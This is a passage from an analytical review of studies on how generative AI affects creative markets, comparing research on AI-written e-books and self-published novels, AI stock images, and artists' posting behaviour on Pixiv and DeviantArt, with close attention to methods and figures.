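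New songs also had an easier time in the experiment than they would in a real market. Participants had only 48 songs to look through, and no song had a head start. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing, reviews and product placement add to it. A new song today starts with no plays and competes with songs that have millions, so a list ranked by popularity puts it at the bottom. The experiment did not test late arrivals, but its second version suggests that few people would scroll down to them.

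New works therefore depend on the few people willing to try something nobody has recommended. If a work needs 20 such listeners before its play count indicates its quality, 1,000 works need 20,000 trial listens and 3,000 works need 60,000. A streaming service could help good newcomers by reserving places in its recommendations for unplayed songs. But when only 0.85 percent of works are good, a listener trying songs at random would go through about 118 for each good one, compared with 44 before the newcomers came, and many would give up long before finding one.

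## Market studies: books on Amazon

Theory doesn't settle how good the newcomers' works are or how many established makers give up. E-books on Amazon are a good place to measure both. Amazon has more than two thirds of the world's e-book market, lets anyone publish through its Kindle Direct Publishing service, and shows how many readers have rated each title. Two studies of these books used the same AI detection software but seem to contradict each other. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before the AI boom now release more books than they did then. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found that novels without AI text earn less per title than they used to.

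### Counting new books

Nobody publishes a full list of new e-books, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted them through Amazon's advanced search page. They searched for English-language e-books by category and month of release, from 2020 to 2025, and recorded the number of results. Amazon rounds large result counts to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories they added up the totals of 148 subcategories.

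Amazon gained about 100,000 new e-books a month until the middle of 2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The annual count rose from 1.29 million in 2022 to 1.76 million in 2023, 1.84 million in 2024 and 3.08 million in 2025, 2.4 times the 2022 figure. Growth differed greatly by subject. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, the number of new travel books grew ninefold, sports and outdoors nearly sevenfold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold. General literature and fiction grew by about 30 percent, and education books declined slightly.

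ISBN counts missed the early part of this growth. Traditional publishers give each book an ISBN, an international identification number, but many self-publishers don't get one because Amazon assigns its own identifier. The ISBN count that Reimers and Waldfogel cite fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, while Amazon's total was still rising slowly. The jump appeared in the ISBN figures a year later. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, publishers and authors registered 4.17 million titles in the United States in 2025, of which about 3.5 million were self-published. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports 2.5 million self-published titles in 2024. The Week's *When bots write books* puts the rise in all titles at 33 percent, which implies about 3.1 million in 2024. Reimers and Waldfogel's figure for that year is 2.37 million, so the two must come from different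 counts.

Amazon could settle the count of AI-generated books because it knows every title it lists and requires authors to declare AI-generated text, though it does not show readers the declarations. In *'They're likely to get squeezed'*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson answered questions about the novels study with a general statement on content rules and safeguards, and did not contest the figures.

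### Ratings as a measure of quality

To find out what the extra books were like, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 331,360 e-books, about 160 from each category in each month, and weighted it to represent all ten million releases. They defined quality as how much people want a book and measured it by the number of people who had rated it.

The economists used rating counts because they had no sales figures for these books. They tested this substitute on earlier e-books whose sales a data company had estimated. The correlation between ratings and sales was almost 0.4 a month after release and reached 0.6 after about seven months. Rating counts are therefore good enough for comparing averages over thousands of books but unreliable for any single title. Fewer than half the sampled books had any ratings.

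New books have also had less time to collect ratings. The economists recorded ratings in February and April 2026 and used the rate at which books of each age gained them to project every book's total at six years. For a book that came out in late 2025, most of that total is projected. The method assumes that the book will gain readers at the rate older books did in early 2026, so it would overstate recent books' totals if attention per title keeps shrinking.

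The results matched the pattern of more works with lower average quality. After 2022, average quality fell, as did the quality of the book at any given percentile, but the quality of the book at a given rank rose. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most-used books of the month were no better than in other categories. Beyond rank 600, each 1 percent of growth in releases was associated with about 1.2 percent more ratings for the book at a given rank. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, grouped the ranks in hundreds instead of two hundreds and showed no gain in the top 100 but gains across the next thousand.

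In that first version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 100th best book of the month in a category sells an average of 2,291 copies over five years, and the 1,000th best sells 397. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57. So the improvement came among books that find a few dozen to a few hundred buyers. Readers who only look at the bestsellers would not have noticed any change.

### What the detector found

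Releases could have grown for reasons other than AI. To check, Reimers and Waldfogel ran the free previews of 48,193 of the sampled books, about 1,000 words each, through an AI detector from the company Pangram. They classed a book as AI unless the detector rated its preview fully human. It rated 95 percent of the previews as either all human or all AI.

The detected share of AI books was close to zero through 2022. It reached 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. Few people could have written a book with AI before 2023, so Pangram was raising few false alarms in those early years. A rough check also supports the later figures. If AI accounted for all the growth in the number of books since 2022, it would have produced 27 percent of the books in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025. The detector's averages for those years were 23,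 34 and 53 percent. Rogelberg reported a similar figure for one subject from another company's software, Originality.AI, which flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 recent books on religion.

AI books attract far less use. They are projected to get 61 percent fewer ratings after six years than other books from the same category and month. Their average score is about 0.2 stars lower, and they cost about half as much ($7.94 against $16.46). Some of the difference may come from readers avoiding books they suspect a machine wrote, regardless of quality. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 some AI books reached the higher ranges of use, where there had been none in 2023.

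### Who uses AI

An AI book could be weak because of the tool or because of the person using it. To separate the two, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 e-books published between 2008 and 2025 in eight small subcategories, including romantasy (romance set in a fantasy world), mysteries with women detectives and US travel. This was enough to follow authors through their careers. They then ran the detector on 9,120 recent books by a random sample of those authors.

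More than 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of the books by authors who had published earlier. Among the earlier authors, the least successful were the most likely to use AI. In 2025, books with AI text got 78 percent fewer ratings than other books. When the economists compared books by the same author, those with AI text got only 29 percent fewer. They conclude that most of the gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't.

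AI use may not cause the remaining 29 percent gap. An author might use AI for a quick side project that would have sold less anyway, and write the main series by hand. Authors who had published more AI books before did not reliably do better with the next one. The same-author gap has shrunk from 35 percent in 2023, but by less than the margin of error.

These findings support part of the case for access. Many people have published their first book, and AI text is common in these books. But a newcomer here means any author name new to the eight subcategories, and one person can use many names. The newcomers also reached few readers. In the January version, authors who started in the AI period were less likely than earlier authors to have a book among a month's 500 most-rated, and much more likely to publish books ranked below that.

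### Why the estimated gain for readers shrank

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By May, their estimate was 7 percent for 2025. The data barely changed between the two versions, but they used a different comparison. In the latest revision, they replaced "Quality" in the title with "Usage" and described the gain in the abstract only as modest.

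The January comparison was between two hypothetical markets, one in which authors had produced every book on sale the way they did in 2020–2022, and one in which they had produced every book the way they did in 2023–2025. With equal numbers of books, readers in the second market would have been 13 percent worse off, because the average book was worse. But authors released 6.7 million books in the later period, up from 3.6 million in the earlier one, and with that increase readers would have been 21 percent better off. The gain would have been 24 percent if the number of books had doubled and 53 percent if it had tripled. This method attributes the whole increase to AI, including any extra books that people wrote without it. It also assumes that the surge lasts until new books have replaced all the older ones on sale.

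The May comparison removed the AI books from one year's releases. By that method, AI books added 0.44 percent to consumer surplus in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025. The size of the gain depends on a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a new book takes readers from other new books rather than adding to total reading. The economists used 0.443, from their earlier work. At 0.75 the gain for 2025 would be 3.2 percent, and at 0.25 it would be 9.8 percent.

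The true gain is probably below 7 percent. That figure is a share of the surplus from one year's new e-books, so the gain relative to all books on sale, including older ones, is smaller. The method also treats every AI book as one that would not exist without AI, but some are by authors with long careers who might have written them anyway. The formula also leaves out the time people spend searching. Counting AI books that went undetected would raise the figure.

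### A study of self-published novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied how AI books affect other books. They chose self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, because its readers want a steady supply of familiar stories, which AI can provide. They excluded titles whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, which removed books with practically no sales and probably much of the slop in the other study. They then drew 15,000 of the remaining novels at random, of which 14,419 had usable sales data. All were published between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained AI text.

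The researchers got the full texts by buying the e-books, borrowing them from online libraries or asking the novelists for them. Pangram's software split each chapter into passages and labeled each passage. A novel's AI score was the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. Novels scoring above 25 percent counted as having substantial AI text, and this section calls them AI-heavy. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures through June 2026.

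| AI text in the novel | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of passages | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each novel's preorders and first 90 days of sales. AI-heavy novels had a smaller share of sales than of titles, and they made up only about a tenth of the top 5 percent of sellers. Moving the cutoff does not change the pattern. Novels with more than half their passages flagged were 15 percent of titles and 7.9 percent of sales.

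But the AI-heavy share of copies sold per quarter rose from 0.2 percent at the start of 2023 to 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also ranked the sampled novels in each genre every week, and the AI-heavy share of the top 25 rose from about 1 percent to 23 percent. Because these rankings include only the sampled novels, unlike Amazon's own charts, it is not hard to reach the top 25 in a small genre with few sampled novels on sale.

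The researchers also measured how much the bestsellers reuse existing phrases. They searched for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes of Google's index of books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning novels without AI text, and 19 percent in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. One AI book, for example, has "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". This overlap does not show that anyone copied a particular book. AI-heavy bestsellers reused more than human ones, but human genre writers were already reusing such phrases about twice as much as prize-winners.

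The study has a legal purpose as well as an economic one. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on books, Judge Chhabria wrote that market dilution could decide whether such training is lawful, but that the plaintiffs had not shown it. Jane Ginsburg, a member of the research team, is at Columbia Law School, and the publisher that supplied the sales data has an interest in the result. These facts don't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders cannot easily recalculate them because the data are private.

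### Authors who release dozens of titles a year

Both teams found authors whose output is hard to explain without AI. In the eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected in full, the year's tenth most prolific author released about 20 books annually from 2015 to 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Thirty-six authors who first appeared in 2024 or 2025 already had at least 50 titles each. One had 456 titles with a total of 37 reader ratings, and the other 35 authors had no ratings.

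Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such output is the exception. They tracked 824 pen names that had released at least one AI-heavy novel, and only 38 percent published faster afterwards. Of the 385 that went on to release more AI-heavy novels, 75 percent sped up, and the most prolific put out dozens of books a year, nearly all of them AI-heavy. The true numbers must be higher, because a random sample of titles includes only some of each author's books. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) describes Amazon's cap of two new titles per format per week, which would still allow about a hundred novels a year.

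Some AI-heavy novels earned a lot. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. Readers spent $25.5 million on AI-heavy novels in the year after each author's first one, and $8.8 million of that was spent on books by fifteen pen names. The top pen name brought in $1.7 million from only eight sampled titles. These sums are before Amazon's share.

Publishing many books does not always bring high earnings. A romance writer using the name Coral Hart, cited in the study, reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or some 250 per novel. The top earners also do not show that people without writing skill can now succeed, because the study has no information about who is behind the pen names. An experienced romance writer who drafts with AI would look the same in the data as a beginner.

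### Did novels without AI lose sales?

In the novels study, the catalogue of sampled novels grew 38-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number of titles that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold.

Much of this growth comes from the choice of starting date. The sample begins in January 2023, so the first quarter's catalogue contains only the books that came out in those three months. If authors had released the same number every quarter, the catalogue would still have been 13 times as large after 13 quarters. Faster releases account for the remaining factor of three.

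The gap between titles and revenue also arises partly because older books earn less. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every quarter after that. In the 13th quarter, 1,300 novels are selling, 13 times as many as in the first, but quarterly revenue has risen only from $10,000 to $34,000. Revenue per selling title has dropped from $100 to $26, even though the number of new novels each quarter and the earnings of each novel at a given age have stayed the same.

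Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only each novel's launch earnings. Among novels without AI text that sold at least one copy, those released in 2023 earned an average of $23,877 at launch, while those released in 2025 earned $19,739, or 17 percent less. The price per copy rose, so the drop came from lower sales, which fell from 5,282 to 3,844 copies per novel. If anything, these figures understate the drop, because the researchers did not count advance orders from before January 2023, which lowers the earnings of the earliest novels.

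Revenue per novel without AI text fell in seven of the eight genres. The table shows the change alongside the share of the sample's top 25 places held by AI-heavy novels in early 2026.

| Genre | AI-heavy share of top 25, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue per novel without AI text, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller, crime | 33.5% | −37% |
| Crime and suspense romance | 24.3% | −35% |
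| General and contemporary fiction | 21.8% | −38% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | 20.3% | −36% |
| General romance | 15.7% | −8% |
| Science fiction, adventure, dystopian | 15.7% | −4% |
| Sports romance | 12.6% | −19% |
| Fantasy, supernatural, horror | 5.8% | +35% |

The best evidence of harm in either study comes from comparing genres. In the four genres where AI-heavy novels held more than a fifth of the top places, other novels lost over a third of their launch revenue. They lost less where the AI-heavy share was smaller, and gained in the genre where it was smallest. A general slump in reading would not by itself produce that pattern. The causation could partly run the other way, though, since AI-heavy novels get into the top 25 more easily in a genre where human-written novels are selling badly for some other reason. The comparison also covers only eight genres, and their AI-heavy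 shares are unstable. Science fiction's rose from 16 to 39 percent in the following quarter.

The researchers also report that novels without AI text hold 88 percent of the top places when AI-heavy novels are scarcest in a genre's new releases, and 63 percent when they are most common. This comparison is weaker because it pools months from the whole period. AI text spread through every genre over time, so the months when it was scarce are mostly early and the months when it was common are mostly late. The drop could therefore reflect anything else that changed between 2023 and 2026.

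Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that the harm might come through Amazon's lists of related titles. As more AI books match a given search, they fill those lists, and a little-known author's book may no longer appear. This is plausible, but the researchers could not see Amazon's recommendations or advertising. They did find that the gap between AI-heavy novels and the others was smaller in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, whose members can try an unknown book at no extra cost.

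### Other explanations for the fall

Three other things could have lowered the average for novels without AI text. The first is an ordinary swing in the market. Launch revenue for these novels rose slightly in 2024, to $24,316, before falling in 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the 2024 rise to something that affected the whole market, since all three groups of novels gained. A market-wide change could also have caused part of the 2025 fall. The study has no sales figures from before 2023, so it can't show whether 2023 and 2024 were normal years or unusually good ones.

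Between the two years, novels without AI text shrank from 66 to 53 percent of the novels that sold. If successful authors had begun using AI, moving their sales out of this group would have lowered its average even if no author lost readers. Average revenue from AI-heavy novels doubled from $5,776 to $11,576, which fits this explanation, although better tools could have had the same effect. However, Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors are the ones who take up AI, and their departure should have raised the average of those who stayed. The researchers could have tested this by following authors who never used AI, but they compared groups of books.

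Finally, the detector might miss AI text that authors have disguised or edited heavily. Undetected AI novels would be counted in the group without AI text and pull its average down. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole fall, 34 percent of the supposedly human novels of 2025 would have to be undetected AI novels if these earned as much as the detected ones, or 17 percent if they earned nothing. In Pangram's own tests, the detector missed 0.14 percent of AI texts. Even if it does far worse on edited novels, it probably does not miss enough to explain the fall.

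False alarms matter more for the middle group, whose books contain up to 25 percent AI text, than for the AI-heavy group. Pangram reports a false alarm rate of 0.04 percent. If a novel has 250 passages and that rate applies to each separately, about one human-written novel in ten will have a passage wrongly flagged and be counted in the middle group. That group therefore probably includes some authors who never used AI. False alarms would hardly ever put a human-written novel in the AI-heavy group, because about a quarter of its text would have to be wrongly flagged.

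### Can both studies be right?

Most of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Reimers and Waldfogel found no displacement in the number of books people release. They grouped authors by the month of their first book, adjusted for the decline in authors' output over their careers, and found that output from those who started between 2010 and 2022 held steady until the middle of 2023 and then rose. According to the latest abstract, they found these authors' output without AI stable, so the increase came from books containing AI. The yearly totals are consistent with this. Excluding detected AI books, there were 1.35 million new books in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million new books in 2022.

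Authors can keep publishing while earning less, and Caves's "art for art's sake" predicts that many will. Dilution can therefore happen long before crowding out, or without it. A group's total output can also stay steady when half its authors quit, if the rest publish twice as much. Books take time to write, so an author who became discouraged in 2025 may still have released a novel that year.

The findings on use are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average use of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text sold 27 percent fewer copies each. Part of the difference comes from the kind of average used. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithms of the ratings, which keeps a few huge sellers from dominating and so describes the typical book. In a plain average of revenue, one novel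 that earns $600,000 counts as much as about a hundred typical ones. The median novel without AI text earned $6,640 at launch in 2023 and $6,334 in 2025, a fall of 5 percent. Both studies therefore show little change for the typical human-written book.

The losses were mostly among novels that sold better than the typical one. The average still falls by 16 percent after the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of books at each end, so the losses were not confined to a few exceptional hits. This fits poorly with the idea that little-known authors suffer most, but it is consistent with a market in which AI-heavy novels compete for the readers who finish a book every few days and used to buy most of what sold well. The study leaves out books that never sold, so it cannot show whether readers stopped finding some authors altogether.

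Reimers and Waldfogel also covered 30 categories, most of them nonfiction, so a loss among strong-selling genre novels could easily go unnoticed in their totals. Their preview method would also classify a novel as human-written if its author wrote the first chapter by hand and generated the rest. Their advantage over the novels study, which has no baseline, is three years of data from before AI books became common.

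Readers may have gained while authors lost. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that readers might benefit from more variety and lower prices, and that the net effect is unclear. The evidence on books so far resembles what Mikey Shulman predicted for music, where each work has less value but the audience gets somewhat more. But the measured gain to readers is small, and the 17 percent loss, if AI caused it, fell on authors who had not used AI.

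## Market studies: stock images and online art

One stock-image marketplace allowed AI images in some parts of its catalogue but not in others. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this split to measure how AI images affected buyers and sellers. The novels study could not make this kind of comparison because it had no AI-free genre.

Stock images are pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license, for example to illustrate an article about gas prices. Goldberg and Lam studied a marketplace, which they do not name, that offers almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 it announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them, and the change took effect six months later. It still refused AI images that showed real brands or were meant for news use, mainly because of copyright.

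### Comparing two parts of one marketplace

Goldberg and Lam divided part of the catalogue into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search keyword. AI images remained forbidden in the 395 markets for brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla, but sellers could now offer them in the rest, which covered subjects such as "tennis ball" or "road rage". The markets held about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers in total.

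The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average brand market gets 40 new images a month before the change and 44 after it, while the average open market goes from 40 to 88. Judging by the brand markets, the number in the open markets would probably have risen by 10 percent anyway, to 44. The policy therefore doubled it. A simple before-and-after comparison would count the whole rise as an effect of AI, including any part due to the season or the economy.

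The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. They did so before December 2022, which supports this assumption. But a photographer who faced AI competition in pictures of tennis balls could have switched to photographing Starbucks shops, which would make the loss in the open markets look too large. In a check meant to reduce this problem, the estimated fall in images made without AI was 13 percent instead of 20.

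### More images, more sales, fewer sellers without AI

The table shows the change in the average open market per month after the site began accepting AI images. The first column gives the figures from the introduction of the 2025 paper. The second gives the estimates from that paper's results tables, converted to percentages. The third comes from a newer abstract of the same study, which Goldberg presented in May 2026 at the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

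| Monthly outcome | 2025 introduction | 2025 results tables | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers of images made without AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | – | −20% | −15% |
| Images sold | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | – | −32% | −28% |
| Predicted quality of new images | +2% | +1% | +10% |

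Some of the gaps between the first two columns look like mistakes. Goldberg and Lam estimated changes in logarithms, but the introduction seems to present two of those estimates, 0.786 for images and 0.390 for sales, as percentages. The introduction also reports that variety rose by 28 to 35 percent, while the results tables give 2.8 to 3.5 percent, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Variety here means how far new images are from the market's earlier average, measured with image embeddings. The 2026 abstract is less positive about variety. It describes AI images as heavily bunched together, which may limit their value to buyers, and images made without AI as moving into niches.

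The fall in sales of images made without AI is more certain than the rise in total sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that every sale came in the image's first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, the rise in total sales shrank from 48 percent to 13 percent, while the fall in sales of images made without AI stayed at about a third.

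"Predicted quality" needs similar care. Goldberg and Lam trained software on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that had not, the software picked the one that had sold about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The measure therefore reflects how much a new image resembles those that used to sell, and it can't identify an unfamiliar kind of picture that buyers might like more.

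The number of sellers without AI counts people who uploaded at least one image made without AI in a given month, so its fall can include photographers who switched entirely to AI as well as those who quit. Most of the fall came in the first six months after the announcement, when the number of these sellers dropped by 16 percent and their output by 14 percent. Few AI images were on sale yet, so the sellers were responding largely to the prospect of AI images or to the policy itself.

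### When more choice drives buyers away

Goldberg and Lam's model includes the effort of searching, which the formula that Reimers and Waldfogel applied to books does not. Potential buyers first decide whether to search the site, and more of them do when the selection is large and the typical image is good. Each person who searches then looks at one image chosen at random and licenses it if it suits them. Sellers, with or without AI, enter the market as long as they expect to cover their costs.

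The model predicts congestion, in which extra images shrink the market, when the new images lower the odds of finding something suitable by more than the larger selection makes up for. Suppose a site has 100 images, each of which suits 25 percent of buyers. Let the share of people who search equal the chance that a random image suits them, plus 8 percentage points for every 100 images on offer. Of 1,000 potential buyers, 330 search and about 83 buy. AI sellers then add another 100 images:

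- If each new image suits only 5 percent of buyers, the average chance drops to 15 percent. Now 310 people search and about 47 buy.
- If each new image suits 20 percent, the average chance is 22.5 percent. Now 385 people search and about 87 buy.

In the first case, the market loses almost half its sales even though every original image is still there. In the second, sales rise slightly but the number of images doubles, so the chance that any one image sells drops by almost half.

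The marketplace looked like the second case. Total sales rose, but the share of new images that sold fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 34 percent. Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers mostly avoided congestion while sellers faced much tougher competition. Real buyers can find images more easily than buyers in the model because they see a page of thumbnails sorted by relevance. With better search, a site can hold more poor images before buyers start to leave.

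### Who gained and who lost

The results varied between markets, which the averages don't show. Goldberg and Lam counted a market as large if it held more than the median of 374 images before the change. They also split markets by whether their images mainly show people. These figures are again converted from the results tables.

| Type of market | New images | New images made without AI | Sales of images made without AI |
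|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | −38% |
| Mostly people | +145% | −17% | −32% |
| Mostly other subjects | +87% | −23% | −31% |

Small markets, where few people had been supplying pictures for unusual searches, gained most from the tools. Total sales there rose by 63 percent, against 35 percent in large markets. This is good evidence for the supporters' case, because the new images met a demand that photographers had found too expensive to serve. Sellers without AI also cut their output less and lost fewer sales in small markets than in large ones, even though the paper's abstract describes niche markets as "particularly at risk" and AI took over a larger share of production there.

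The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone recognizable in a picture. Goldberg and Lam think this gave photographers a legal advantage, because an AI-generated face may still resemble a real person. Photographers did keep uploading more in markets for pictures of people than elsewhere, but their sales fell just as much, so the advantage may have kept them working without protecting their income.

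It is less clear how sellers who stayed with traditional methods fared. In the 2025 tables their sales fell by 32 percent and their number by 22 percent, so sales per remaining seller fell by about 12 percent. In the 2026 figures, sales and the number of sellers fell by almost the same percentage, so sales per seller hardly changed. The predicted quality of their images rose, which suggests that weaker sellers left first. Yet a larger share of the remaining sales went to a few sellers, so some of those who left must have had a substantial business. Sellers earned little per picture, since they get a third of the net price, which comes to $1 per use in Goldberg and Lam's example.

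### Why the result may depend on the marketplace's checks

The marketplace's staff review every submission for technical quality and originality, and software and people both look for near-duplicates and unlabeled AI images. One seller on a forum advised others to check AI images for flaws at 200 to 300 percent magnification before uploading. The marketplace was paying for review to keep the pass rate for bad work low, so the buyers in the study never saw the worst AI images.

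Reviewing submissions cost money. Another forum post claimed that the marketplace had hired many more moderators because 85 to 90 percent of the million items it added each week were AI-made. Goldberg and Lam have no similar marketplace without review to compare, so they can't say how much of the benefit to buyers came from the reviewers and how much from the AI tools.

Labels also helped. Sellers had to disclose any use of AI, and the marketplace suspended those who lied and removed their images. Buyers, unlike Amazon's readers, could see the labels and filter out AI images, so the extra searching that critics fear is less of a burden for those who dislike AI images most.

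Buyers of stock images also differ from listeners and readers. They want a picture that fits an article and that competitors have not used, so most images sell once or never, and hits matter little. They can judge a picture from a thumbnail in a second, whereas a song takes minutes and a novel hours. The marketplace charges the same for every image, so AI sellers can't undercut photographers, who can't charge extra for work done by hand.

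Prices can change in other markets. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied a Chinese site where customers commission pictures, after an image generator leaked online. It reported that average prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures are inconsistent if read as simple market-wide changes, because 121 percent more orders at 64 percent lower prices would bring in about a fifth less revenue. Still, the fall in prices shows that artists can lose out through lower prices, which cannot happen on the fixed-price marketplace.

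Other stock sites have also had to manage large numbers of AI images. The photographer Robert Kneschke counted about 313 million AI images on Adobe Stock and 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), though Adobe disputes the share. Adobe has limited uploads but still accepts labeled AI images that meet its technical, legal and quality standards, according to its *Submit generative AI content* (updated June 2026).

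### Did artists on sharing sites post less?

Most people who post art online don't sell it directly, so an increase in AI images affects them mainly by changing how much attention their work gets. Pixiv, a Japanese site, is the largest place for sharing art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). For *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026), Kim, Jin and Lee collected every Pixiv post from before and after October 3, 2022, when the American company Anlatan released NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style.

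By November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, but only 4 percent of new comics were, because the image generator could not keep a character looking the same in every panel. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, leaving out anyone who joined after the generator's launch. Relative to comic artists, illustrators posted 10.1 percent less in the six months to March 2023.

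The decline was mainly among the most active illustrators. The top 1 percent, who had been posting about 12 or more pictures a month, posted about 15 percent fewer. The less active half posted 7 percent more, possibly because AI helped some of them with sketches, though Kim and colleagues call that speculation. Studies that follow only successful artists may therefore overstate the average effect.

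Illustrators also lost attention. Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures, fell by around 30 percent per illustration relative to comics, and many artists depend on them to find paying subscribers. Part of that gap could come from viewers who moved from illustrations to comics, since each move would widen it from both sides. Franchises that attracted more AI pictures lost more bookmarks, which general changes in taste would not easily explain. Posting showed a similar but weaker pattern (p = 0.075). The illustrators most exposed to AI also began avoiding the tags that AI users favored and drawing characters from more franchises.

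Pixiv provides some of the clearest evidence on access. Fewer than 0.5 percent of established illustrators turned mainly to AI, while 23,145 new illustrators did so, about one in six of those who joined after the launch. These newcomers posted 15 pictures a month on average, ten times as many as established illustrators. They made about 90 percent of the AI pictures and so produced nearly all the extra supply. Kim and colleagues could not tell how many were beginners rather than experienced artists using a new account.

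Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, an American art site that launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first included members' work in the training data by default. She compared digital artists with people who make jewelry, dolls and other crafts, looking only at artists who did not use AI and whose work the site had featured. Digital artists posted 21 percent less after the launch, though this does not show that they made less art. They were no more likely than the craft artists to stop posting altogether, but Lin could not observe artists who had already deleted their accounts.

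About 1,500 of these artists also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24 percent less on DeviantArt but no less on Instagram. They apparently kept making art but withheld it from a site they no longer trusted, more to protest the lack of consent than because competition had crowded them out. Lin describes similar findings elsewhere. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on the Chinese site LOFTER posted 40 to 50 percent less after it introduced an image generator, and the drop continued after LOFTER withdrew the tool. Peukert and colleagues found that photographers cut their uploads by 40 percent after a stock site released their pictures for AI research.

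DeviantArt's chief denies that artists left, calling the idea "a convenient web troll narrative" (Tubefilter, 2026). He cites almost 110 million registered users, up from about 36 million when the web company Wix bought the site. DeviantArt also says that its creators sold $23 million of work in 2025, 12 times the 2022 figure. Neither figure refutes Lin, because registered accounts include people who only look and can grow in number while artists become inactive, and the sales total does not separate AI work from the rest. The company's figures do suggest that a site can prosper while some of its original artists withdraw.

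These studies cover the first months or years of image generators. Current tools keep a character consistent much better than the 2022 version of NovelAI did, so comic artists have probably lost the protection that made them a useful comparison group.

### What happened to artists who adopted the tools

The early evidence on adopters is more encouraging. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (March 2024), Zhou and Lee reported on more than 50,000 artists and 4 million works on a large art-sharing site, including 5,800 artists known to have adopted AI. They compared each adopter's work before and after adoption with the work of artists who had not adopted AI or had not yet done so. Adopters' output jumped in the first two months and then settled at a higher level than before, with an overall gain of 25 percent. The share of viewers who marked a work as a favorite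 rose from 2 percent to 3 percent by the sixth month.

Adopters' pictures became more alike on average, both in subject and in style. The most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual, but the most unusual styles did not. Adopters who found new subjects earned the most favorites, whether or not their earlier work had been original. This fits the advantage trained artists showed in the prompting experiment. Favorites were spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists.

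People choose whether to adopt AI tools, and someone whose interest in art has just revived may both post more and try AI. Zhou and Lee tested for this and found no sign that it explained their results, but they could not assign the tools at random. Favorites per view also do not show that audiences as a whole were better off, since the people who click on an AI picture may be those who like such pictures.

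In a follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) examined whether adopters were finding new ideas or only making more pictures. They described the subject of each work in words and placed it on a map of ideas, where similar subjects lie close together. To find the most unusual works, they drew the tightest boundary that enclosed all the works and counted those at its corners. Adopters produced more of these than similar artists who did not use AI, but a smaller proportion of their work was this unusual. The researchers found no gain beyond what the extra output explained.

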